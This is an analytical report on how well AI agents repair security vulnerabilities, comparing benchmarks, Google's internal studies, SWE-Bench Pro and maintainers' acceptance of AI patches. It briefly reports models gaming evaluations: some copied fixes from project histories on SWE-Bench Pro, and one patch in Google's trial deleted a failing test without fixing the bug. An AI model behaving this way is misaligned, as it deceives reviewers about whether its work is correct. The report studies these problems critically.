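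Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewing patches may take too much work. In a passage Wheeler quotes, they write that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch can often write a correct one. At a clean rate of 26%, a reviewer would read nearly four patches for each one worth keeping. The argument is plausible for flaws of this difficulty, but the study didn't time any reviewers, and a reviewer may learn something useful from a failed patch.

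### Earlier work and presentation

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticizes the quality of the 1Password paper's research. The paper claims there is very little prior work on the subject and cites only 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts. It omits a paper on common mistakes in security research with language models, and AutoPatchBench, in which Meta had already compared patches that stop a crash with patches that are correct. Hussain also found arithmetic errors and points out that the paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. She asked for a correction or retraction.

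Hussain once worked for Trail of Bits, as did all three authors just before their current jobs. Her criticisms show that the team was careless, and the paper on common mistakes might have helped it design better grading. But a short list of references doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Meta's results support the same conclusion.

### 1Password's reply and the October revision

1Password replies that the first phase of the study was meant to imitate constraints that developers plausibly work under, including default settings, limits on cost and mistaken information about the flaw. It accepts that these constraints may have held the agents back, and says it would be useful to find out next whether stronger verification would change the results. It has published all 6,480 patches, including the 400 excluded ones, and the software that generated and graded them, which allowed critics to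 recount the results.

The October 26 revision narrowed the claim. The paper's title, which had referred to "Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches", now refers to patches for "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". The accompanying blog post also has "complex" and "novel" in its title. According to the caption of the post's main chart, the average includes prompts of mixed correctness and hides large differences between flaws. The main percentages did not change. Hoodlet is not an author of the revision.

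The blog post does not mention that the grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time, or that the graders missed most of the faulty Copy Fail patches. The August paper says the researchers originally expected AI to fail or add new flaws in more than 30% of cases, but the blog post says they expected a success rate above 67%. The observed failure rate of 53.9% confirms the first prediction and contradicts the second.

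1Password also asked the AI companies for comment. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them as well as inspecting them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers. The advice to run patches also applies to the study's own grading, since running them might have caught some errors that the models missed by reading.

### What carries over to large codebases

A company cannot apply the 26.0% to its own backlog as a failure rate, because the team selected flaws for the complexity of their fixes, and many production flaws need only a local change. CyberScoop also notes that the study left out stronger models already available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer ones have been released since.

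The study also doesn't isolate the effect of codebase size. Chrome is far larger than Gemini CLI, but their flaws also differ in language, type and the kind of fix they need. Even a complete ranking of the six clean-fix rates couldn't show which of these differences made a flaw hard to repair.

The evidence is better on how complex fixes go wrong. Even flyingpenguin accepts that the models tended to repair the route shown in the exploit and miss parallel routes to the same flaw. 山下 adds that they overlooked related code in other files. Anyone can confirm such failures by reading the published patches, without relying on a model's grades. The failures also match the narrow guards that Shen and colleagues found on PatchBench. They are a particular danger in large codebases, where more routes can lead to the same faulty operation and other teams may own some of those routes. For a flaw of this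 kind, a patch that stops the reported exploit still needs a reviewer who knows where else the operation is used.

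## Company code: Google's internal bugs and private commercial repositories

Chrome and the Linux kernel are as large as many industrial systems, but anyone can read their code, and models have probably trained on it. Tests on a company's private code are the most direct evidence of whether benchmark scores carry over. Such tests are scarce because companies seldom publish their bugs, code or failed patches. A bug report can expose trade secrets or help an attacker, and even an agent's logs may contain confidential code. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a survey of research on language models in software security, found that studies of vulnerability repair still depend heavily on benchmarks and open-source projects, which limits what they can show about production.

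Google has published two studies of bug repair in its own codebase, one of which followed the patches through human review. Scale AI, which builds benchmarks, has published scores on private code it bought from startups. Scale's tasks are general software work, such as adding features and fixing ordinary bugs, so the scores are only indirect evidence about security repair.

### Google's bugs compared with public ones

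Google keeps its main code in one huge repository, in many languages, and builds it with in-house tools. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, January 2025) compared 2,000 fixed bugs from Google's internal tracker with SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 bugs from public Python projects.

| | Google's bugs | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Most common languages | Java, C++, TypeScript, Kotlin, Python | Python only |
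| Reports with at least two likely code names | 18% | about 60% |
| Fixes under 100 lines | about 40% | almost all |

Google's bug reports contained fewer likely code names, which are words such as parse_header or ParseHeader that an agent can search for directly. This gives the agent fewer clues for finding the faulty code. Google's fixes also changed up to twice as many files, and the changed lines were farther apart.

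For the repair test, Rondon and colleagues picked 178 bugs, which they call GITS-Eval. They left out bugs with screenshots, unreliable tests or links to Google's platform for long integration tests. They also left out bugs whose tests required a name or text that the agent could not know, the kind of test that PatchEval's team later had to correct. Fixes had to be shorter than 150 lines, which they describe as the 90th percentile for internal bug fixes. This fits the 40% in the table only if about half of all fixes are between 100 and 150 lines long, so the team probably counted the two differently.

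The selection makes GITS-Eval easier than Google's bugs in general. It may also have removed many security flaws, because the researchers could use only bugs they had permission to read, and companies often restrict access to vulnerability reports.

### Results for people's reports and machines' reports

People reported 78 of the 178 bugs. Sanitizers found another 50, including out-of-bounds memory access and data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once. The last 50 came from a tool that looks for tests that fail when run in a particular order. Only the sanitizer bugs resemble the flaws in most security benchmarks.

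The agent, Passerine, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had five commands: read a file, search the code, edit, build and test, and finish. It attempted each bug 20 times, with up to 25 steps per attempt. A patch passed if it made the tests that reproduced the bug succeed. Three of the researchers reviewed the passing patches and accepted those that behaved the same as the engineers' own fix.

| Reported by | Bugs | At least one passing patch | At least one correct patch |
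|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The gap between the rates of passing and correct patches measures how weak the grading is, and it varies with the check. The gap is 44 points for the test-order bugs because the check ran the tests in only one order, so a patch could make that order work and still leave the tests dependent on each other. It is only 8 points for the bugs that people reported, where the check was the developer's test, which the agent never saw and which Rondon and colleagues consider strict.

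In both columns, a bug counts if any of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. Google would also need a way to pick the correct patch from as many as 20. Its internal test system, which runs many more tests for each project, might help, but the researchers did not use it to grade the patches.

Passerine used the same tools in the same repository for sanitizer bugs and human-reported bugs but did much better on the sanitizer bugs, so unfamiliar tools alone can't explain its low success rate on human-reported ones. A more likely cause is that the agent couldn't find the faulty code. When it produced no passing patch, it edited the right file in 53.8% of attempts on machine-reported bugs but only 3.5% of attempts on human-reported bugs. Machine reports usually include a way to reproduce the failure. Without one, the agent often searched repeatedly,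 and it never ran a test in 66% of its failed attempts on human-reported bugs.

The human-reported bugs also needed larger and more scattered fixes, so better reports might not close the whole gap. In GITS-Eval, the machine-reported bugs were about as complex as those in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and more practical version of SWE-bench, but the human-reported bugs were more complex. For security work, the comparison suggests that an agent will do better with a fuzzer's crash report than with a customer's description of odd behavior.

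Rondon and colleagues did not run Passerine on SWE-bench, so there is no public score to compare with its results at Google. The study shows what one agent could fix in a company's code, but not how well a benchmark would have predicted that. Passerine's model is also long out of date. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the documentation for Google's current repair agent, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer models would very probably fix more of the 178 bugs.

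### The 2024 trial on sanitizer bugs

A year before GITS-Eval, Google had put patches written by language models into its own code. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes a system that tried to fix sanitizer bugs found in C, C++, Java and Go code that engineers had already merged. A small model, trained on thousands of past bugs, first chose the file most likely to need a change. The system then sent this file, with the error message and its location, to several language models in turn, and ran the tests and the sanitizer on each proposed fix.

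The first models fixed about 5% of the bugs. A version of Gemini trained on coding tasks, including several thousand of Google's earlier sanitizer fixes, fixed 15%. Since the model and its training changed together, the result doesn't show how much Google's own fixes contributed.

Patches that passed the automatic checks went through two rounds of human review:

- In the first round, reviewers rejected 10% to 20% because the patch didn't fix the problem or made the code worse.
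- The engineers responsible for the code then accepted about 95% of the rest without discussion.

Together, these figures mean that between 76% and 86% of the passing patches went into Google's code without discussion, several hundred of them by the end of January 2024. That share is well above the 62% of Claude Code's passing patches that reviewers later judged correct on the AIxCC flaws. But many of Google's fixes were simple. The system did best on bugs where a program reads a variable before it has been set, and the fix for these is often to set a starting value.

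Acceptance is also a weaker standard than correctness. Nowakowski and Keller note that reviewers questioned these patches less often than patches by people, and suggest the reviewers may have trusted the technology too much. A hurried reviewer might have accepted some of the bad patches in the trial. One removed the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and another made the code run one step at a time and added a comment that it could no longer run in parallel. The report doesn't include counts of patches that engineers changed before accepting or later reverted, so we can't tell from it how many accepted patches were wrong.

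The 15% and GITS-Eval's 62% both concern sanitizer bugs at Google, but they aren't comparable enough to show a fourfold improvement in a year. The 2024 system could change only one file, while Passerine could search the whole repository and had 20 attempts at each bug. Passerine's researchers had also already removed the bugs that were hard to test. Nowakowski and Keller mention no such filtering, so the 15% is probably closer to the share of incoming bugs that a system of that time could handle. Meta cites both studies as forerunners of its AutoPatchBench.

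### CodeMender

Google's later work has a much larger scope but offers less to measure. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. These fixes show that an agent can produce acceptable patches in very large programs. However, the number of fixes alone doesn't give a success rate, and the projects are public rather than private company code.

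In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender can attach a patch to the report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the system compiles each patch, confirms that the crash is gone and runs tests for regressions. It sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code. During the trial period, Google engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them.

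Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches CodeMender has proposed, how many Google's reviewers rejected, or how many maintainers accepted. Google must have at least the first two numbers, and they would be valuable because OSS-Fuzz bugs arrive continuously and nobody selects them for being easy to repair. The results of the human review would still need to be reported separately, because if engineers rejected half of the patches, a high acceptance rate among maintainers would reflect the reviewers' screening as much as the agent's ability.

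Companies can now also use CodeMender on their own code (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, language models check each fix for lost functionality before a developer reviews it. The developer's review matters because the model graders in the 1Password study often disagreed with people.

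### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

The closest thing to a direct test of transfer is outside security. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, gave the same models similar tasks from public and private code. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

- 731 public tasks, from 11 open-source repositories
- 858 held-out tasks, from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale keeps secret to check for overfitting
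- 276 commercial tasks, from 18 private repositories that belonged to early-stage startups

Scale can't legally release the startups' code, so it publishes only the scores. For the open-source sets, it chose projects with licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expect these licenses to discourage AI companies from training on the code, though they don't prevent it.

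Each task comes from a real change in the project's history. The reference solutions average 107 lines in four files, far more than the typical fix in PatchEval. A patch must pass new tests for the change without breaking old ones. Engineers prepared a working build for every task, and people rewrote the task descriptions and added detailed requirements. Without these additions, GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, partly because the tests required particular names that the agent was no longer given.

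Most models scored lower on the private code. The 2026 public scores below come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. The 2026 private scores come from a copy of Scale's private leaderboard made in September by Morph, which sells coding models.

| Model | Year | Public | Private | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
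| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Together, the five models from 2025 scored about a third lower on the private set than on the public one, and the four from 2026 scored about 18% lower. The proportional drop may be shrinking, but the harness also changed between the two years. The margins of error are about 4 points on the public set and 6 on the private one, so the drop for Opus 4.6 could be chance, but chance would not easily explain the other three 2026 drops.

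Some published comparisons show much larger drops because they compare runs with different limits. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the private one, an apparent loss of 33.6 points. But the 42.7% came from a run with no cost limit. With a limit of $2 and 50 turns, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the same public tasks. Scale Labs compares its private results for Opus 4.1 with the limited public run, which suggests that the 2025 private runs had the same limits. If so, 25.1 of the 33.6 points came from the limits and 8.5 from the change of code.

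Results may differ for the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest public score, 89.9%, according to Morph, but Anthropic measured it with its own harness. Morph's copy of the private leaderboard has no entry for Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much of that score would carry over to private code.

### Possible reasons for the drop

Both sets use the same kinds of tests. If the tests are equally good on each, weak grading affects both scores about equally and mostly cancels out in the difference between them. The drop would then combine two terms from the earlier equation, contamination (B − U) and difference in tasks (U − P), though for general coding rather than vulnerability repair.

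Outsiders can't check whether the private tasks have equally good tests, because those tasks are kept secret to prevent contamination. OpenAI's audit, which found about 30% of the tasks broken, covered only the public set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. If a larger share of the private tests reject valid patches, part of the drop in scores comes from the tests rather than the models. Scale released a corrected version of the benchmark with 642 validated tasks in September 2026, but it covers only the public set.

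Models may score lower on the private set because its code is new to them, which is the explanation Deng and colleagues had in mind when they designed the benchmark. A model may have trained on the public projects and their fixes despite the licenses, but it is very unlikely to have trained on the startups' code. The held-out set could help to test this explanation. Its code is public but its tasks are not, so a lower score there than on the public set would suggest that developers had tuned their models to the published tasks. A further drop from the held-out set to the private one would be consistent with models being less familiar with the private code. Scale has not published any held-out scores.

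Leakage could also raise the public scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied fixes from the projects' version histories. But the drops in score on private code don't fit this explanation well. Morph cites a test in which Opus 4.6 exploited the history in 21 of 100 tasks, and an audit by Datacurve, which has its own benchmark, that flagged Opus 4.6 for copying but not GPT-5.4. If copying on the public set had caused the drops, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than GPT-5.4, but it lost less than a third as much. Copying could still have affected both the public and private scores if the private repositories also came with their histories.

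The private tasks may simply be harder. On the public set, success rates fell sharply as fixes involved more files. In some repositories every model failed more than 90% of the time, while in others some models solved over half of the tasks. With only 11 public repositories and 18 private ones, a few unusually difficult projects could produce a drop of 10 points. The published margins of error are also probably too small, since tasks from the same repository tend to be similar in difficulty. Deng and colleagues describe the size of fixes and the mix of projects in detail only for the public set, so readers can't compare public and private tasks of equal difficulty.

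The mix of programming languages could also affect the comparison. In 2025, most models did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where results ranged from almost zero to over 30%. If the startups wrote more of their code in JavaScript and TypeScript, as many web companies do, that alone would lower the private scores. Scale could test this without revealing any code by publishing the private scores for each language. Language could also affect comparisons with Google's bugs, because SWE-bench contains only Python, while Google's most common languages include Java and C++.

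Unfamiliar internal tools probably didn't cause the drop in scores in SWE-Bench Pro, because engineers had already installed everything each project needed. At Google, internal tools did cause some trouble. Passerine often began work on a sanitizer bug with a command it didn't have, because the bug report was written for someone with all of Google's usual tools, but it generally recovered on the next step. Missing information was a more lasting obstacle. The agent couldn't open internal documents linked in a bug report, and in one case it tried to ask the user what kind of files were missing, although nobody was there to answer. A company could give an agent access to such documents, but SWE-Bench Pro's public and private scores don't measure how much that would help.

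The startups' repositories are also a limited substitute for a large industrial codebase, because an early-stage startup's code is probably younger and smaller than Google's, with fewer old releases and fewer teams. The drop of 5 to 16 points among the 2026 models therefore mainly reflects a move to private code. Google's study covers a codebase of industrial size, but without a public score for the same agent, it can't show how much more a move to a large system would lower scores.

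## What maintainers did with AI patches

In Google's 2024 trial, engineers accepted nearly all the AI patches they received, but other reviewers had already removed the worst ones. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the project's main code. They consider whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, as well as whether it works. Le and colleagues used developers' tests as a stand-in for this judgment. Few programs that send security patches to real projects publish how many patches maintainers refused, so the best evidence of how well such tests predict maintainers' decisions comes from general software work.

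### METR's review of patches that passed

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Its tests come from the developers' own fixes, much like those in the Northwestern study. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass these tests.

METR paid four maintainers to review patches for 95 of the tasks. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The 296 AI patches came from agents using five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

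The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR asked them to follow their normal practice, with two exceptions. They had no automated checks to consult, because these no longer ran on the old versions of the projects that METR had restored. They also ignored missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

To allow for disagreement among reviewers, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

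On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but maintainers would merge a patch for about 21% of them, a gap of 34.9 points. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 38% of the passing AI patches. METR divides the maintainers' rates by 68% to allow for their strictness, which reduces the gap to 24.2 points. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches.

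The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error leave out this source of uncertainty. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted acceptance rate for passing AI patches would then be between about 47% and 69%, still well below the rate for human patches.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it, and the adjusted gap hardly changed, so minor objections to nearly acceptable patches don't explain most of the gap.

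Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for refusing a patch:

- It did not solve the problem or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- It was poorly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for failure changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. In many cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 produced patches whose only fault was poor code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models.

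The 24-point gap doesn't measure S − B in the earlier equation, because maintainers can refuse a patch that is semantically correct but badly written. Only the refusals for bugs and broken code are evidence of weak grading.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after reviewers comment on it, and better prompts might prevent many of the style problems. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the agents look worse. Leaving out the requirement for tests, however, favored the agents.

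Scores on the automated tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR considers this weak evidence, and counting only the best model of each period shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the current gap could be smaller or larger. The tasks were also small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, which is typical of the security benchmarks but far fewer than many of Google's internal fixes changed.

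OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because models had seen some of its problems in training, so a high score could come partly from memory. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page (September 2026) of the research group Epoch AI.

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches in its study covered 27 tasks, and a valid patch wrongly failed the tests in only one of those tasks. Correcting for such errors made little difference to the results.

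### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has since made the maintainers' decision the basis of a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. An agent receives a real issue from an open-source project and works on it alone. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with maintainer-written criteria for correct behavior, regressions, a clean build, style and the project's conventions.

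Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best current models therefore miss about half the marks when style and conventions count. A fixed list of criteria makes new models easy to grade, but a maintainer reading an actual patch might object to something not on the list.

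FrontierCode and METR's study both concern general software work. A maintainer might accept clumsy code to fix a dangerous vulnerability quickly, or might review a security patch more strictly because a mistake could leave users exposed. Neither source measures which happens more often.

### Patch the Planet's first week

Patch the Planet sends security patches to real projects, whose maintainers decide whether to accept them. OpenAI provides the models, and engineers from Trail of Bits use them to find flaws and prepare fixes. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. In its first week, in June 2026, the program produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues (public problem reports) across 19 projects.

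Trail of Bits (2026) published the full list and last updated it on June 22:

| Who wrote the change | Merged | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits engineers | 28 | 27 |
| The projects' own maintainers | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 27 |

The list has no category for refused pull requests, and it doesn't show how many patches maintainers changed before merging them. Maintainers accepted 51% of the engineers' patches if open pull requests count as failures, and 100% if only finished decisions count. Neither figure is a reliable acceptance rate, because a patch that had been open for a few days could still be merged or refused.

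Eight of the nine changes by maintainers were for aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. Trail of Bits had reported the flaws privately, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. People who know the code that well may be able to write a patch faster than they can check someone else's. Another project, apparently the programming language Go, asked for reports only, and 18 of the 32 issues still open on June 22 were for Go.

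Many of the 28 merged changes did not repair vulnerabilities, so the merges don't give a success rate for vulnerability repair. Ten went to RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic code, mostly to correct its arithmetic on very large numbers. Seven went to Python's website and release tools. One of these added an automatic security check to the website's build process and fixed the problems the check found. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes.

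They also measure a team of experts working with a model. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* quotes one project saying the program's reports were better than any others it had received that year. Trail of Bits chose the comments, and this one praises the reports rather than the patches. The program later used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and OpenAI's October *Patch the Planet* update credits PHP's maintainers with leading the fixes.

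Mierczuk and colleagues give two examples of the limits of AI patching, both of them patches from the program. One is probably the faulty fix for freenginx, a project that took part in Patch the Planet and whose flaw is not among the six in the 1Password study. flyingpenguin instead counts that fix as a human failure.

The June list gives flyingpenguin's view some support. It contains five freenginx issues that led to a fix but no merged pull request from Trail of Bits, so the project's own developers may have written those fixes, though they could also have adapted a model's draft. Trail of Bits says that in its program, experts direct the models, check the findings and work on the code with maintainers. If so, a bad patch is a failure of the whole process, including human review, and doesn't show how often a model working alone gets a fix wrong. Two patches that critics selected can't show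 how often the program fails either.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

The November 2026 GitHub post *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports. The reports went privately to six open-source projects, an average of about 16 each.

The findings came from a multi-model Microsoft scanning system code-named MDASH. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), some of the team behind it came from Team Atlanta, which won the AIxCC final.

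If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the findings became reports. Most of the findings may have been false, or many may have been duplicates or too minor to report. Checking this many findings before reporting them spares maintainers a lot of reading. However, the 99 figure counts only reports, so it doesn't show how many proposed fixes the six projects merged, changed or refused.

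### How many Glasswing findings maintainers patched

Anthropic has published figures on a much larger scale. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected companies access to its Mythos models to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. The May figures in this table come from a mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2026) that quoted Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates every month or two.

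| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

For the most serious flaws, the share was higher. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports patches for 75 of 530 flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. It gives three reasons why there were so few:

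- Many reports were recent. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details.
- Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic has to search for these patches and probably misses some.
- Maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

By November, the 90 days had passed for the early reports, so the first reason could no longer explain most of their shortfall. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the early reports may have been duplicates or mistakes, so the share of real flaws left open was probably somewhat lower.

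Duplicates were common enough that the total number of reported flaws fell between October and November when Anthropic stopped counting many of them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). False reports also lower the patch rate because they never need a patch, and 3,225 of the 5,087 findings went to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm.

Critics count fewer patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since early September. Poireault's trade-press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats the count.

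*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two figures and found that they measure different things. VulnCheck counted the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better estimate of how many flaws have patches, though outsiders can't check most of it while the details remain private. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already objected to this secrecy in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he found the small number of patches strange and criticized Anthropic for asking readers to trust its data.

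VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison, but its complaint about the burden on maintainers has some support. It reports that curl's developers decided 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess the other 9. Each false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a patch.

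Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning effort reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits the careful check each finding gets before it is reported. The maintainers also had far less to do, with an average of only eight reports per project.

None of these figures measures how often maintainers accept AI patches. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched if a fix appears after the report, whoever wrote it. The low share therefore shows how slowly open-source projects repair flaws that AI finds, and isn't evidence that maintainers refused AI-written patches.

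Companies that work on their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing a Mythos model. In May, Anthropic also reported that customers of its Claude Security product had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for volunteers. The Claude Security figure is more relevant to whether benchmark scores carry over, because it concerns AI patches inside companies. But Anthropic doesn't report how many patches the customers tried and discarded, or whether anyone later found faults in the ones they kept.

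### Acceptance and correctness

An acceptance rate can be higher or lower than the share of correct patches. Suppose an agent sends a project 100 patches, of which 60 are correct, and the maintainers merge 40 of the correct patches and 10 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 50%, lower than the agent's 60% success rate, even though a fifth of the merged patches are wrong.

Maintainers can miss the same things that tests miss and merge wrong patches, as happened with plexus-utils and with the kernel's first fix for Copy Fail. A merge shows that someone with authority over the code found the patch good enough at the time. That is useful because this person usually knows the project's conventions and may remember why the old code was written as it was. But a maintainer with dozens of reports waiting may read each patch quickly.

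Refusals can be just as misleading. The maintainers in METR's study turned down about 15 of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had previously merged. Some of those patches may have had faults, but others were probably sound and were turned down because a different reviewer had different preferences or the project's standards had changed.

Saucer (2026), who works on the data-querying tool Apache DataFusion, writes in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* that he received three pull requests for the same problem in one day, all apparently straight from an AI agent. A project needs only one solution to a problem, so it would normally reject at least two of the three even if all were correct. Saucer also doubts that anyone had checked them. He says that he could have given the issue to an agent himself, but the project lacks time to review the results.

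Some projects refuse certain patches regardless of quality. Go apparently asks for issues without patches, so an agent's acceptance rate there would be zero, and other projects reject anything written by AI. A company that has decided to use an agent wouldn't have such a rule, so counting these refusals would understate how well the agent would do on that company's code.

A merged patch may also differ from the one the agent submitted. If a maintainer asks for three rounds of changes or rewrites half of the patch, the merge is partly the maintainer's work. METR avoided this problem by asking maintainers to judge each patch as submitted, but that made its test harsher than normal development, where reviewers and authors expect revisions.

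Even a correct, merged patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic notes on its dashboard that a released fix may not have reached many users. Companies that depend on the repaired library still have to upgrade it, and Snyk's customers mostly had not.

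## What a valid test inside an engineering organization would require

Benchmark scores and maintainers' decisions are indirect evidence of P, the share of production vulnerabilities that an agent fixes correctly. A company can measure P in its own code, using three stages that become more realistic and riskier. It could first test the agent on vulnerabilities its engineers have already fixed, then run it alongside its engineers on new reports, and finally release reviewed patches gradually.

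Before the first run, the company should settle on a model version, a harness and limits on time and money, and write down what counts as a success. A reasonable rule is that the agent's first submitted patch must be semantically correct, and that a missing patch counts as a failure.

To learn whether benchmark scores carry over, the company also has to run the same agent in the same harness on a public benchmark such as PatchBench, which Google's GITS-Eval study did not do. Comparing one agent's two scores measures the gap between them, but testing five or six agents also shows whether those with higher public scores fix more of the company's flaws, which matters more to a buyer choosing among them.

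### Replaying old vulnerabilities

The sample should come from a complete list of the vulnerabilities that engineers fixed over a set period, such as the past two years. The company should draw cases from the list at random before anyone checks which ones are easy to rebuild. To get enough cases from a small product, it can draw more than that product's share and give each of those cases less weight in the total.

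Some old versions will no longer build, and dropping them would favor the easy projects, as in many public benchmarks. The company can avoid this bias by reporting a range. Suppose it samples 200 flaws and can rebuild the code for 150, of which the agent correctly fixes 90, or 60%. The rate for all 200 is then between 45%, if the agent would have failed on the other 50, and 70%, if it would have fixed them all.

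Each replay starts from the code as it stood when the report arrived, and from the report as first written, since engineers often add the cause later. The agent must not be able to reach copies of the fix, which may remain on release branches, in tickets and chat messages, on the server that stores finished packages, and in the search index of an internal coding assistant. Older history can stay, because the engineers had it too. For the rest of the harness, the company can follow the rules Le and colleagues recommend.

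The engineers' own fix serves as the reference patch, once someone has checked it for faults. The agent's patch has to stop the exploit, pass the existing tests and the developer's test, and give the same output as the reference on harmless inputs. Two experts then review every patch that passes. They also review a random sample of the ones that fail, because a strict test may have rejected a good patch.

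A replay of past vulnerabilities is safe and takes few resources, but it covers only flaws that someone found and fixed. New reports may be different, especially if they come from AI scanners.

### Working on new reports in parallel

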